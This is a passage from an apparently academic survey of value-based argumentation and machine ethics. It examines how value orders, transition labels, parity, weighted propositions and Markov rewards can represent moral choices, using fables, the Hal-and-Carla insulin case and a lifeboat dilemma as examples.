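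Even a complete set of rulings would show only the order that courts have followed. Bench-Capon and Modgil assume that the moral order is at least compatible with the legal one, but they also mention Gandhi and Mandela, whom the authorities punished for justified disobedience. They also accept that the legal order changes over time, and cite Justice Marshall's remark in *Furman v. Georgia* (1972) that precedent gives way to changing values. An order inferred from rulings cannot show whether such a change was an improvement.

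Fables and parables are easier to interpret because their authors wrote them to recommend a particular order of values. The values and the right choice are usually clear. But the fable of the ant and the parable of the prodigal son support opposite rankings of pleasure and life. To choose between them, an agent would already need a view about which moral is right.

One could try to reconcile the two stories by changing the value labels. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest that the ant's refusal may promote justice, while the father's gift may promote mercy. They also suggest that the grasshopper's singing may have entertained the ant, in which case feeding her is fair payment and justice favours it. A story therefore teaches an order of values only to a reader who already knows which values its actions promote. Like court decisions, stories show what a society approves of and may persuade people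 to agree, but neither approval nor agreement justifies the order.

In his 2019 paper, Bench-Capon looks for something firmer than values because, he writes, the preferences between values in models of this kind are subjective and come from individual tastes and aspirations. Even if values are objective, as Plato thought, the preferences between them may not be. If Achilles' choice is acceptable, he says, then either ethics is relative to individual preferences or the choice between work and play is morally neutral.

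Bench-Capon turns instead to needs, which he takes to be common to everyone. The psychologist Abraham Maslow arranged needs in five levels: bodily needs such as food, then safety, love and belonging, esteem, and self-actualisation, or fulfilling one's potential. Bench-Capon puts food at level 1, the communal feast at level 3 and solitary play at level 5 or perhaps 4. If people should satisfy lower levels first, the grasshopper should work in summer.

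He then redefines the moral terms by level of need. A selfish agent puts its own higher-level needs above another's more basic ones. An altruistic agent puts another's more basic needs above its own higher-level ones, and a sacrificial agent puts even another's higher-level needs above its own more basic ones. This definition of altruism is easier to meet than the 2008 paper's definition of nobility. The self-interested Hal would count as altruistic, since he ranks Carla's life above his own money.

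Maslow's theory describes what motivates people, which does not show that they ought to rank needs that way. Bench-Capon's argument therefore also needs the moral premise that people should meet more basic needs first. This is plausible when one person is hungry and another wants to feast. Within a single life, it would count against Achilles, who gave up the most basic need for the sake of esteem. Bench-Capon says in a footnote that he wants only the general idea of a hierarchy and will not try to justify Maslow's details. He also uses his own judgement to assign levels to feasting and play.

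### Ties and the small-improvement argument

All these proposals assume that a moral order exists, but some choices may not fit any ranking. Bench-Capon and Modgil imagine that the ant has agreed to feed the grasshopper in return for her singing, but the harvest fails and there is enough food for only one of them. The ant can keep his word and starve, or break it and let her starve. They consider this a genuine dilemma in which either choice can be justified.

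One might represent the dilemma as a tie. The philosopher Ruth Chang explains why this may be wrong. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, sets out what she calls the small-improvement argument, which Ronald de Sousa introduced and others developed:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is slightly better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good, because anything better than A would then also be better than B.

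Suppose someone is choosing between careers as a lawyer and a philosopher, and neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, an extra $1,000 in the lawyer's salary should settle the choice, but often it does not.

A sceptic may reply that one career is better and the person just can't tell which. Chang answers with a choice between coffee and tea. A person may find that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would still not taste better than the coffee. It is hard to see what she could be missing, since the question is only how the drinks taste to her. The career case is less clear, because people don't have the same authority over which career is better as they do over how a drink tastes to them. Chang argues that careful judges often reach the same kind of conclusion about careers, and that the sceptic has to explain why they would all be mistaken.

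The argument also applies to the equals sign between Hal's life and Carla's. In q0, one of them has to die. If saving Hal would also save a neighbour a few pounds, and the two outcomes were otherwise exactly equal, those few pounds should decide who lives. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to read the equals sign differently, perhaps to mean that neither person has a prior claim.

### Incomparability and parity

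If neither of two options is better and they are not equal, they are usually considered incomparable, meaning that no positive relation of value holds between them. Chang proposes that such options may instead be on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal that still makes them comparable. This matters because she thinks a choice between options can be justified only if they are comparable.

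Her argument for parity compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Suppose neither is more creative than the other and they are not equally creative. Imagine a very bad sculptor, Talentlessi, who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. A series of small improvements, each in a single respect, leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. If no such improvement can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too.

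This is the weakest step in Chang's case. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that it exploits the vagueness of "comparable", much as the paradox of the heap exploits the vagueness of "heap". Elson argues that Chang's reply about vagueness deals with only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine the argument. *Parity and Comparability* raises the worry that the premise about small improvements begs the question, since it leaves very little room for incomparability. The small-improvement argument does not depend on this premise, and it still counts against exact equality even if parity does not exist.

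Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, explains parity without relying on the chain of sculptors. Developing a proposal by Joshua Gert, he defines value relations by the preferences a rational person may have. One option is better than another if rationality requires a person to prefer it, and two options are equal if it requires indifference. They are on a par if a person may rationally prefer either one.

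He represents this with a set of permissible orderings. In the career example, one permissible ordering might put the improved legal career first, the original legal career second and philosophy third. Another might put philosophy first, the improved legal career second and the original third. Both orderings rank the improved legal career above the original, but they differ on whether law ranks above philosophy, which is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. Rabinowicz later accepted that the model faced several objections and tried to meet them in *Value relations revisited* (2012) by reinterpreting preference.

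### One order or several

A total order ranks every pair of items, while a partial order may leave some pairs unranked. The table shows what each kind of order can represent, assuming it allows ties.

| Structure | Exact equality | Incomparability | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One total order | a tie | no | no |
| One partial order | a tie | a gap | a gap, which looks the same as incomparability |
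| Several admissible total orders | a tie in every order | no | the orders disagree |
| Several admissible partial orders | a tie in every order | a gap in every order | the orders disagree |

Chang objects that partial orders leave out some of the attitudes a rational person can have towards a choice. Carlson's *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness* partly answers this by arguing that, under some plausible assumptions, one can define parity using only the relation "better than". If so, a partial order may contain enough information to identify parity, but one has to look at more than the missing ranking between the two items.

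A value-based argumentation framework loses even the distinction between a tie and a gap, because an attack succeeds in both cases.

The framework does allow a set of audiences, though, and one could restrict this set to morally admissible orders. Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe the self-interested and noble orders as the morally reasonable ones. Suppose an action is required if both orders recommend it and optional if only one does. Then, when Hal knows the facts, he must take the insulin in q1 and must both take it and pay in q2. In q3 he must take it but may choose whether to pay. The morally correct order gives the same verdicts.

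The results differ in q0. Hal should live under one order in the pair and Carla under the other, so the pair leaves the choice open, whereas the morally correct order requires Hal to leave the insulin because of the one-way attack in the graph. The pair also handles a small improvement better. Saving a neighbour a few pounds would not change who should live under either order, so the choice would stay open.

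Using several orders also avoids a single answer that reflects only the designer's view. Bench-Capon and Modgil think some diversity may be useful, with agents that hold different orders taking on different social roles.

An individual agent can end up worse off if it switches between admissible orders. Suppose it has the improved legal career and swaps it for philosophy, using the order that ranks philosophy first. It then switches to the other order and swaps philosophy for the original legal career. Each swap was permissible, but the agent is now $1,000 worse off by either order. To avoid this, it has to keep to one admissible order or take its earlier choices into account.

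## What a plus or minus on a transition leaves out

All the rankings in the last section used labels that somebody had already put on the diagram. A label does not record why a step has its sign or how much the value gains or loses. Describing the same step differently can also change its label.

### The missing reason

A sign assigned by the valuation function δ need not depend on the facts that differ between the two states. Atkinson and Bench-Capon criticise their own earlier model for this in *States, Goals and Values* (2014). They write that its values were "simply labels on transitions", with nothing to show which change in circumstances justified them. They repeat the criticism in the 2016 journal version.

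As worded, the argument scheme links an action to a value through a goal, but the formal version only requires that some fact changes and that some value gets a plus sign. For example, when the ant feeds the grasshopper, the grasshopper gets food and the ant loses his surplus. The 2014 statement of the scheme allows a goal to be a fact that becomes false. The ant could therefore meet every formal condition with the absurd argument that he should feed the grasshopper in order to get rid of his surplus, and that this promotes her life.

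Atkinson and Bench-Capon replace δ with a set of explicit rules, Δ. Each rule, or clause, has roughly this form:

- A step promotes (or demotes) value V if goal G is true (or false) in the current state and true (or false) in the target state.

A final clause makes a step neutral for a value unless another clause applies. The goal can be a single fact or a term the designer defines from several facts, so different combinations of facts can satisfy it. The clauses allow for four kinds of goal.

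| Kind of goal | Current state | Target state |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | false | true |
| Remedy | true | false |
| Maintenance | true | true |
| Avoidance | false | false |

This helps with the ant's gift, which has a plus for the grasshopper's life although she is alive before and after it. The plus could come from an achievement goal (she has food) or a maintenance goal (she stays alive). Both clauses would put a plus on the gift, but only the maintenance clause would also put one on a summer of playing, because she survives it. With δ, the designer could enter the plus without choosing between the two clauses.

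### Mary and Jane

Clauses also make it possible to argue about a label. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's example, Mary and Jane each live in the UK with a partner, and each has been offered a job in Australia that would make her rich and famous. Their partners would stay behind. A person counts as successful if she is rich and famous, and as separated if she and her partner live in different countries.

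Mary and Jane have the same three values: money, relationship and happiness. They also agree on the facts, including that neither relationship would end. But they have different clauses for happiness:

- For Jane, a step promotes happiness if she is successful in the target state.
- For Mary, a step demotes happiness if she has a partner now and is separated in the target state. It promotes happiness if she has a partner now and is not separated in the target state.

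Moving to Australia therefore gets the following labels.

| Value | Jane | Mary |
|---|---|---|
| Money | + | + |
| Relationship | = | = |
| Happiness | + | – |

Jane has no argument against moving, so she goes. Mary stays if she ranks happiness above money. Ranking relationship above everything else would not change either decision, because moving is neutral for that value. They differ in what makes each of them happy, which a ranking of values cannot express.

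In the earlier model, Mary and Jane would simply have had different diagrams. Now Mary can ask whether Jane will be happy so far from her partner, and Jane can ask whether Mary will be unhappy about giving up the chance of success. Evidence can help answer both questions. For example, if Jane was miserable during an earlier separation, she has a reason to change her clause.

The drawback appears when each woman convinces the other and both adopt all the clauses. Moving then promotes happiness through success and demotes it through separation, so they must rank the clauses within a single value as well as the values themselves. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest using loss aversion, the tendency Kahneman and Tversky described for people to care more about avoiding losses than making gains. Maintenance and avoidance goals would then come before achievement and remedy goals, and both women would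 stay. In a stronger version, the agent compares the kinds of goal first and uses the value order only to break ties. A loss-averse Mary would then stay even if she ranked money above happiness.

Under this rule, restating a fact as its negation turns an achievement goal into a remedy goal and a maintenance goal into an avoidance goal, so it never turns a gain into a loss. But the choice of facts still matters. In her question, Jane treats the chance of success as something Mary already has. If the model includes that chance as a fact, staying at home destroys it, and there is a loss on each side. Loss aversion is also a finding about how people choose, and showing that they ought to choose that way would take a further argument.

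Clauses still leave a need for reasons, since someone can always ask why success should count as happiness. Verheij (2013), in *Arguments About Values*, considers how to model arguments about which values an outcome promotes. He uses DefLog, a language that extends Dung's frameworks and can represent reasons for claiming that one statement supports another. Atkinson and Bench-Capon accept that their own account has to take something as given, and they prefer to start from values rather than desires because "I want it because I want it" explains nothing.

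### The missing amount

A clause can compare quantities, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon use this to distinguish two attitudes to a value. A maximiser always counts more of the value as better, while a satisficer stops caring about further gains once she has reached a threshold.

Their example is an employee who works eight hours a day at 10 an hour and can take on a ninth hour. This would raise her income from 80 to 90 and cut her free time from 16 hours to 15. For a money maximiser, any increase in income promotes money and any decrease demotes it. For a money satisficer, an increase promotes money only if her current income is below the threshold, and a decrease demotes it only if her new income is below the threshold. The clauses for leisure work the same way.

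An employee can be either type for each value and can rank either value first, which gives eight kinds of agent. The table shows three of the ten situations that Atkinson and Bench-Capon work through. Each cell gives the choice of an agent who ranks money first, then the choice of one who ranks leisure first.

| Situation | Maximises both | Satisfices both | Maximises money, satisfices leisure | Satisfices money, maximises leisure |
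|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is above both thresholds with or without the extra hour | more / same | same / same | more / more | same / same |
| The extra hour would take her below her leisure threshold but not her money threshold | more / same | same / same | same / same | same / same |
| A pay cut takes her below her money threshold, even with the extra hour | more / same | more / more | more / more | more / more |

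Only the agents in the first column always follow their value order. For the other agents, the order makes no difference in these three situations. In the second row, even an agent who maximises money and ranks it first turns down the extra hour, because Atkinson and Bench-Capon assume that no agent will drop below a threshold she has reached to gain more of the other value.

An employer who needs overtime may therefore do better to cut pay than to raise it. People who already earn enough will not work longer for a higher rate, and some may work less. A cut that takes them below their threshold gives them a reason to accept the extra hour. Atkinson and Bench-Capon compare this to a Giffen good, which people buy more of when its price rises. When bread gets more expensive, for example, poor households may have to give up ham and buy more bread.

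One entry in the last row does not follow from the clauses. After the pay cut, both incomes on offer are below the money threshold. Elsewhere in the full table, a money satisficer who maximises leisure and ranks leisure first refuses the extra hour when her income would be too low either way. By the same reasoning, she should refuse it here.

Thresholds make a label depend on how much the agent already has, but the label is still only a sign. When an agent is below her threshold, a rise of 10 and a rise of 1,000 both get a plus.

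### One life and five lives

This matters most when the quantity is a number of people. Suppose a lifeboat can reach either one swimmer near the harbour or five people on a sandbank before the tide comes in. Anyone it does not reach will drown. The trip to the sandbank would also scrape the hull.

If the model has a single value for life, δ can give each trip only one sign for it. Each trip saves somebody and leaves somebody to drown, so both get the same sign, a plus if the designer marks the rescues or a minus if the designer marks the deaths. The sandbank trip also gets a minus for property.

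If an agent can save either one person or five from drowning, both rescues get a plus for life, because the label doesn't record how many people are saved. If saving the five would also damage the agent's paintwork, that rescue gets a minus for property. An agent that ranks life above property then finds a tie on life, compares the labels for property, and saves the one person instead of the five.

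The argument graph does little better. The two arguments for a rescue have the same value and attack each other, so there are two preferred extensions. The objection about the hull belongs to both, because nothing defeats it and it cannot defeat an argument from life. When the same thing happened with speed cameras and driver education, Atkinson and Bench-Capon favoured the policy that did not override an objection. Their tie-break would send the boat to the single swimmer. It would also favour education over cameras if education prevented 50 deaths a year and cameras prevented 500, since both policies would get the same plus for life.

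Giving each swimmer's life its own value, as in the case of Hal and Carla, does not solve the problem. It produces five arguments for the sandbank and one for the near swimmer. If the six lives rank equally, the single argument can defeat each of the five, and each of them can defeat it. There are still two preferred extensions, because the framework does not add up arguments on the same side. *Preference based argumentation* lets one argument promote several values, but we would still need a rule for comparing a set of five lives with a set of one. A general method should not commit all its users to the view that numbers should not decide who lives, though some people may hold it.

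A designer can also represent different amounts as separate values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon do this in the river-crossing puzzle, where returning to an earlier state demotes the farmer's progress. Rowing a possession back to the first bank is a smaller setback, so they give it its own label, ranked below progress. One could similarly rank "saving many lives" above "saving a life". The designer would have to decide on these grades in advance and rank each against every other value. Saving five lives and saving six would still count as equal if they fell within the same grade.

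A more direct repair is to count lives and consider property only if the numbers are equal. This sends the boat to the sandbank without requiring anyone to say how much property a life is worth. But lower-ranked values can then affect the choice only when the options tie on lives, and exact counts tie much less often than plain signs do. A policy that saved 1,001 people would beat one that saved 1,000, even if it took away much of everyone else's freedom.

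Avoiding this would require exchange rates between values, so that a large enough loss of freedom could outweigh a small gain in lives. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others*, relate value-based argument to expected utility, which weights the worth of each outcome by its probability. Verheij (2016), in *Formalizing value-guided argumentation for ethical systems design*, notes that formal models typically compare values either qualitatively or quantitatively. A quantitative model can rank five lives above one without ignoring everything else, but somebody has to supply the numbers, and a ranking of values was attractive partly because it did not need them. Bench-Capon and Modgil list the extent to which an action promotes a value as a subject for future work.

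### Three descriptions of the ant's refusal

Even when a label includes reasons and amounts, it depends on how the designer describes the step. The table shows the ant's refusal described in three ways, as self-indulgence, as justice and as failure to pay for the grasshopper's song. The value order is the same for all three, with justice first, then life, mercy and pleasure.

| Description of refusing | Labels for refusing | Labels for giving | Verdict |
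|---|---|---|---|
| The ant keeps his feast | pleasure +, life – | life + | give |
| She gets what she deserves | justice + | mercy + | refuse |
| He leaves a debt unpaid | justice – | justice + | give |

Bench-Capon and Modgil give reasons for each change of label. The grasshopper knew that she would need food in winter, so by playing she was relying on the ant's good nature. If a moral code is meant to sustain a society, people have to treat summer work as normal, and the ant may even have a duty to punish the grasshopper. Feeding her in exchange for her song need not take much from any one ant, because one grasshopper can entertain a whole colony.

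Describing the refusal in terms of what the grasshopper deserves also leaves something out. She still dies if the ant refuses, but the transition no longer has a minus for life. For an audience that ranks life above justice, the ant should feed her if the minus is included but may refuse if it is omitted. A general clause that death demotes life would make the omission easier to notice, because it would apply to the refusal however else one described it, and the designer would have to delete the clause to remove the minus.

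The argument about payment is harder to assess. The model would need a record of the summer to include the fact of whether the ant enjoyed the song. Even then, someone has to answer the moral question of whether enjoying a song he never asked for puts him in debt before writing "justice +" on the arrow. In *Value-Based Reasoning and Norms*, Bench-Capon adds more detailed states, a history and finer descriptions of actions to the model so that it can accommodate more complex norms. These additions would let a designer include the song, but they would not settle whether it created a debt.

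So whoever labels the transitions does some of the moral reasoning before the agent starts, and how much depends on the value. In the insulin case, anyone who accepts the definitions of life and freedom can work out the labels from the facts, which leaves most of the moral disagreement for the ranking. But marking the refusal as just already requires judging that the grasshopper has no claim on the ant's food, and a ranking that puts justice first only repeats that judgement.

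Atkinson and Bench-Capon's example of two trains shows how a moral priority can move from the ranking into a label. The trains run on separate circular tracks that share a narrow tunnel, and they will crash if both are in it at once. Each train is modelled as an agent with two values, progress and safety. If both agents rank safety first and are waiting at the tunnel, neither will ever enter.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon then change the eastbound train's definition of progress, so that entering the tunnel counts as progress only when the other train is away. The eastbound train now has no argument for entering while the westbound train waits. If the westbound train knows this, it can go ahead. The change breaks the deadlock but builds a concern for safety into the definition of progress. The eastbound train would give way even if it ranked progress above safety, so an observer could not explain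 its caution from its value order.

A fixed list of values would limit the designer's freedom. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that van der Weide and colleagues took their values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, but that it remains common to choose values for the particular problem because a general list often fits badly. Even a list that includes justice does not determine whether the ant's refusal is just.

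Clauses help more, because they are general. If an ant adopts the rule that it promotes justice to refuse food to someone who chose not to work, he has to apply that rule to his own children too. If he finds that unacceptable, he has a reason to revise the rule. But two people can each apply a different rule consistently, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon expect that the clauses will almost always have to vary between agents because they involve subjective judgements. So two people may still disagree about a label after giving their reasons for it.

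### Values on facts instead of changes

Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, propose removing values from the transitions. They object that a label on a transition relates a value to whole states, so it is unclear which facts make the transition good or bad. They also object that such models encourage an agent to promote a value without checking whether it already has enough of it. For example, one beer may make a person happy, but eight will give him a hangover. They know that agents can be modelled as maximisers or satisficers but consider this too complex.

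Their alternative gives each agent two sets of weights. One set records how important each value is to the agent, and each of these weights serves as a minimum standard. The other records the weight the agent gives each proposition on each value. A proposition passes the agent's filter if it meets the standard for every value relevant to it. For example, the more someone cares about taste, the better a coffee must be for them to accept it.

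The paper's worked example has four propositions and two values, Q and P, which could be privacy and law enforcement. The agent's standard is 1 for Q and 2 for P.

| Proposition | Weight on Q (needs 1) | Weight on P (needs 2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 2 | 1 | fails |
| p2 | 2 | 2 | passes |
| p3 | 3 | 2 | passes |
| p4 | 1 | 3 | passes |

p1 does better than necessary on Q, but this cannot make up for its low weight on P. (Wyner and colleagues describe Q as the value with the higher requirement, but their weights and their program give that role to P. With the standards the other way round, p1 would pass and p4 would fail.)

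The agent then makes plans using STRIPS, a classic planning method that describes an action by the facts it requires, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. The agent may use only actions that introduce acceptable propositions. Wyner and colleagues start from a state in which p1 and p2 are true and set p4 as the goal. Three actions are available:

- O1 requires p1 and p2, makes p3 true and makes p1 false.
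- O2 requires p2 and makes p3 true.
- O3 requires p3 and makes p4 true.

The agent can reach the goal with O1 and then O3, or with O2 and then O3. The filter allows both plans, although p1 is still true at the end of the second. It would exclude a version of O3 that made both p1 and p4 true, because that action would introduce p1. The agent may therefore leave something unacceptable in place but must not bring it about. Wyner and colleagues also define a stricter rule, which requires an action to remove any unacceptable fact that it uses as a precondition. The second plan satisfies this rule too, because O2 does not have p1 as a precondition.

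Weighted propositions show which facts matter and need far fewer entries than δ, although general clauses save almost as much work. The speed-camera model has three pairs of opposite propositions and three values, so an agent needs 18 weights. The model's eight possible states give 56 ordered pairs of different states, and δ would need up to 168 signs to cover them all, although the available actions connect only a few of the pairs.

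The saving is smaller when facts matter only in combination. Whether living in Australia is good or bad for Mary depends on where her partner lives. Wyner and colleagues allow complex propositions, so an agent could put a weight on "separated", but someone would have to define that term, as in Atkinson and Bench-Capon's revision.

Weights also don't resolve the lifeboat case. If "one person is safe" has a weight of 1 on life and "five people are safe" has a weight of 5, a standard of 1 permits both trips, and Wyner and colleagues leave the choice between permitted actions to future work. A standard of 5 rules out the trip to the single swimmer, but it would also rule out that trip if she were the only person in danger. If the model counts any drowning that follows from a trip as an unacceptable result of that trip, the agent is not allowed to launch the boat at all. A filter works well when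 some option is good enough in every respect, but it helps little with a choice between bad outcomes.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon had already given a reason in 2014 for keeping values on transitions. They point out that reaching a state in which one has 100 promotes wealth only if one had less before. For a maximiser, moving from 50 to 100 gets a plus, while moving from 200 to 100 gets a minus. In Wyner and colleagues' model, the proposition "the agent has 100" has the same weight in both cases, and the filter allows either move if 100 meets the agent's standard.

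This reply is a strong objection to a model based only on results, but it does not apply to every value or every agent. A satisficer with a threshold of 100 would mark the fall from 200 as neutral, which matches the filter's result. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's own clause for Jane does not depend on where she starts, since any step that leaves her successful counts as promoting happiness. Clauses can therefore express values that depend only on the resulting state by omitting the condition on the current state. Weights on propositions can capture a change only if the state also records what the agent had before.

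The choice between the two approaches therefore depends on the value. For hunger, whether a person has enough to eat at the end usually matters most. For property, the change matters as well. Someone whose savings fall from 200 to 100 has lost something, whether through theft or by choice, even if 100 is plenty to live on.

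## Promises, desert and other values that depend on history

A transition's label depends only on the states before and after the step, but many moral judgements also depend on how the earlier state came about. For example, giving someone food keeps a promise only if somebody made one.

### One state, two histories

Bench-Capon describes two ways the grasshopper can reach winter with nothing to eat. She may have played all summer, or she and the ant may have agreed that she would take a year off while he worked, and that she would repay him later. Both stories lead to the same state, q6, and so to the same outgoing arrows and labels.

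Bench-Capon judges the two cases differently. If the grasshopper had an agreement with the ant, she has done nothing wrong, and he would break a promise by refusing to feed her. If she was idle, he has a reason to refuse, because feeding her would encourage her to live off his work again. No set of labels fits both cases, because labelling refusal as promoting justice means the ant acts justly even when he breaks his word, while leaving that label out gives him no reason of justice to refuse a grasshopper who plays every summer.

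The right answer may also change from one winter to the next. Bench-Capon suggests tolerating one or two offences, since the offender may reform and the two may then reach an arrangement that suits both. But he cites simulations in which norms collapsed without punishment, so the ant must eventually refuse the grasshopper. He also thinks people who fail to punish may deserve punishment themselves. To judge the ant on that basis, an observer must know about the grasshopper's idleness and the ant's earlier leniency.

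One useful arrangement is to take turns, with each agent working one year and playing the next. But every summer starts in q1, so an agent whose action depends only on the current state will do the same thing every summer. Two such agents could instead each toss a fair coin every summer. Even if a worker always feeds a player, there is a one in four chance each year that both will play and starve. Their chance of surviving ten years is (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6%.

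### Patterns that labels cannot require

Labels have a further limit, even when an agent makes its choices in different states. Suppose the ant spends the first half of the summer at a north field and the second half at a south field. Working at one field produces enough food, and working at both would exhaust him. So he should work at one field and rest at the other, in either order.

If his choice in each state depends only on the labels of the steps leaving it, the labels cannot require this. Here is a short proof, worked out for this example and not taken from a published source:

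1. In each state s, the labels on the outgoing steps and the value order determine a set C(s) of acceptable actions.
2. A policy assigns an action to every state. It is acceptable if its action in each state s belongs to C(s).
3. Suppose the policies "work north, rest south" and "rest north, work south" are both acceptable. Then C(north) contains both work and rest, and so does C(south).
4. It follows that working at both fields is acceptable, and so is resting at both.

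In general, the acceptable policies form the product C(s₁) × … × C(sₙ), which contains every combination of acceptable choices. With two states and two actions there are four policies, and a designer might want to accept any of the 15 non-empty sets of them. Only nine of these sets are products. With four states and two actions, only 81 of the 65,535 non-empty sets are products.

The missing sets include some familiar duties. An official may be free to grant or refuse two similar requests, as long as both get the same answer. Someone with two chances to help may have to take at least one.

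The labels can still pick out any single policy. A designer could have the ant work at the north field and rest at the south one. This forbids an equally good alternative but does no other harm if the ant is on his own. Looking ahead helps only if the ant plans the whole summer in advance and keeps to the plan. If he reconsiders at the south field, his remaining options are the same whatever he did at the north one.

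### The same limit in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise its expected total reward. A reward function assigns a number to each step. Later rewards are usually discounted by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, which is the same information a value label uses.

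Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study which tasks a designer can express with a Markov reward function. They define a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, as a partial order on policies, or as a partial order on trajectories, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions. They prove that, for each kind of task, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

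One of their examples has the same structure as the two fields. It has two states and two actions, and the two acceptable policies use each action in exactly one state. Any reward that makes both of these policies optimal also makes the other two optimal. Much as in the proof above, this is because an optimal policy takes a best action in every state it reaches, and best actions can be combined freely. In another of their examples, an agent on a grid may move in any direction but must always move in the same one.

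Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable policies may differ in score as long as each scores higher than every unacceptable one. Rewards can then express the requirement to work in at least one field. If working in a field earns 1 and resting earns 0, then (ignoring discounting) working in both fields earns 2, working in one earns 1 and resting in both earns 0.

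The looser standard does not help with "exactly one field". The rewards of the two mixed policies add up to the same total as those of the two uniform policies, "work at both" and "rest at both", because each pair includes working once and resting once at each field. The mixed policies therefore cannot both score higher than the uniform ones.

| Requirement | State-by-state labels | One reward, acceptable policies tied for best | One reward, acceptable policies above the rest |
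|---|---|---|---|
| Work north, rest south | yes | yes | yes |
| Work in at least one field | no | no | yes |
| Work in exactly one field | no | no | no |
| Do the same in both fields | no | no | no |

These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. Sets of very different policies were harder to express. They also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a finite environment, or determines that none exists, in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem).

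### Priorities and repeat offences

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask when a single reward can replace several. They treat a task as an ordering of all policies, including those that choose at random. This is more demanding than making one particular policy optimal, which a Markov reward can do for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. They require the whole ordering because learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters too.

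Their first theorem is that a single Markov reward can reproduce an ordering based on several rewards only if a weighted sum of those rewards also reproduces it. A lexicographic order compares policies on the most important reward first and uses the next only to break ties. As a corollary of the theorem, no single reward reproduces such an order if at least two of the rewards are non-trivial and neither equivalent nor opposite to each other.

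Suppose saving a life has a weight of 1,000 and a unit of property has a weight of 1. A policy that raises the chance of saving someone by 0.001 gains one point, so it ranks below a policy that protects two units of property. A lexicographic order that puts life first would prefer the first policy. With a larger weight on life, the two rankings would still disagree, but at a smaller probability.

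Skalse and Abate's second theorem limits how Markov rewards can treat repeat offences. Suppose a reward subtracts one point for every offence, and a designer wants another reward that penalises each further offence more than the last. Both should rank all trajectories in the same order, since fewer offences are always better. By the theorem, if two Markov rewards rank all trajectories alike and γ is at least 0.5, the total under one is a positive multiple of the other's total, plus a constant. The second reward can therefore change the scale of the penalties but cannot make them escalate.

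They also consider an agent that tries to make the smallest of several totals as large as possible. At each step, it can add one point to either of two totals, so its best choice may depend on how many points each already has. If the totals are the ant's leisure and the grasshopper's, the agent is deciding whose turn it is to rest.

### Where rewards and labels differ

Labels have an advantage over a single reward because they keep values separate. An agent can rank life above property without an exchange rate between them. Skalse and Abate show that a single reward cannot, in general, represent such a ranking. Some planning methods for uncertain situations also work with several objectives. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025) adapt a multi-objective search algorithm to what they call a Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process, and test it on the decision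 whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

Rewards have the advantage of adding up over time. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) reports that several Markov rewards together can always characterise a given set of deterministic policies. In the two-field example, one total could count the fields where the ant works and another the fields where he rests. If each total must be at least 1, only the two mixed policies pass. Plus and minus signs on separate values do not achieve this by themselves, because an agent that compares them one state at a time never forms a total.

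A designer can loosen both limits by adding information to the states, which lets rewards or labels express more. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains that Abel and colleagues' results concern rewards that are Markov with respect to the same states as the environment.

### Storing the past in the state

One extra fact is enough for the two fields. If the state records whether the ant worked at the north field, the south field becomes two states, and the labels can favour rest in one and work in the other. Similarly, recording whether the ant made a promise splits q6 into two states with different labels, and recording whose turn it is splits q1.

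Each yes-or-no fact added to a model can double the number of states. The model of Hal and Carla has 36 joint states, so five more facts would give it up to 36 × 2⁵ = 1,152. One can easily list five for the grasshopper: whether she has an agreement, whether she played last summer, whether the ant has forgiven her before, whose turn it is to work, and whether she has apologised. The last comes from the parable, where the son repents. Bench-Capon takes his repentance as a reason to expect that he will not offend again.

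Some combinations may be impossible, but the number of possible labels still grows quickly. 36 states give 1,260 ordered pairs of different states, and 1,152 states give 1,325,952. General clauses again avoid the need to write most of these labels individually.

Storing the whole history would avoid having to choose which facts matter, but it soon becomes impractical. The ant and the grasshopper have four joint actions each summer, so ten summers allow 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences of summer choices alone. Abel and colleagues give this kind of growth as one reason to study Markov rewards instead of rewards based on the whole history. The designer therefore has to decide what the agent will remember. This is partly a moral decision, because if the model stores offences but not apologies, the agent cannot treat a grasshopper that has apologised differently from one that has not.

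### Judging a whole sequence of actions

Another approach is to attach values to plans. *Value-based Practical Reasoning* (Luo, Liao and Gabbay, 2022) defines a plan as a sequence of actions that achieves the agent's goal. A plan promotes a value if at least one of its steps promotes it, and demotes a value if at least one step demotes it, so a plan can both promote and demote the same value.

In their example, a robot has to reach a pharmacy to buy medicine for its user. It ranks safety first, then keeping itself in good condition, then the neighbour's privacy.

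| Plan | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut through the neighbour's garden | nothing | privacy |
| Take the normal path and cross the road away from the crosswalk | privacy | safety |
| Take the normal path, cross safely and step through water | privacy, safety | good condition |

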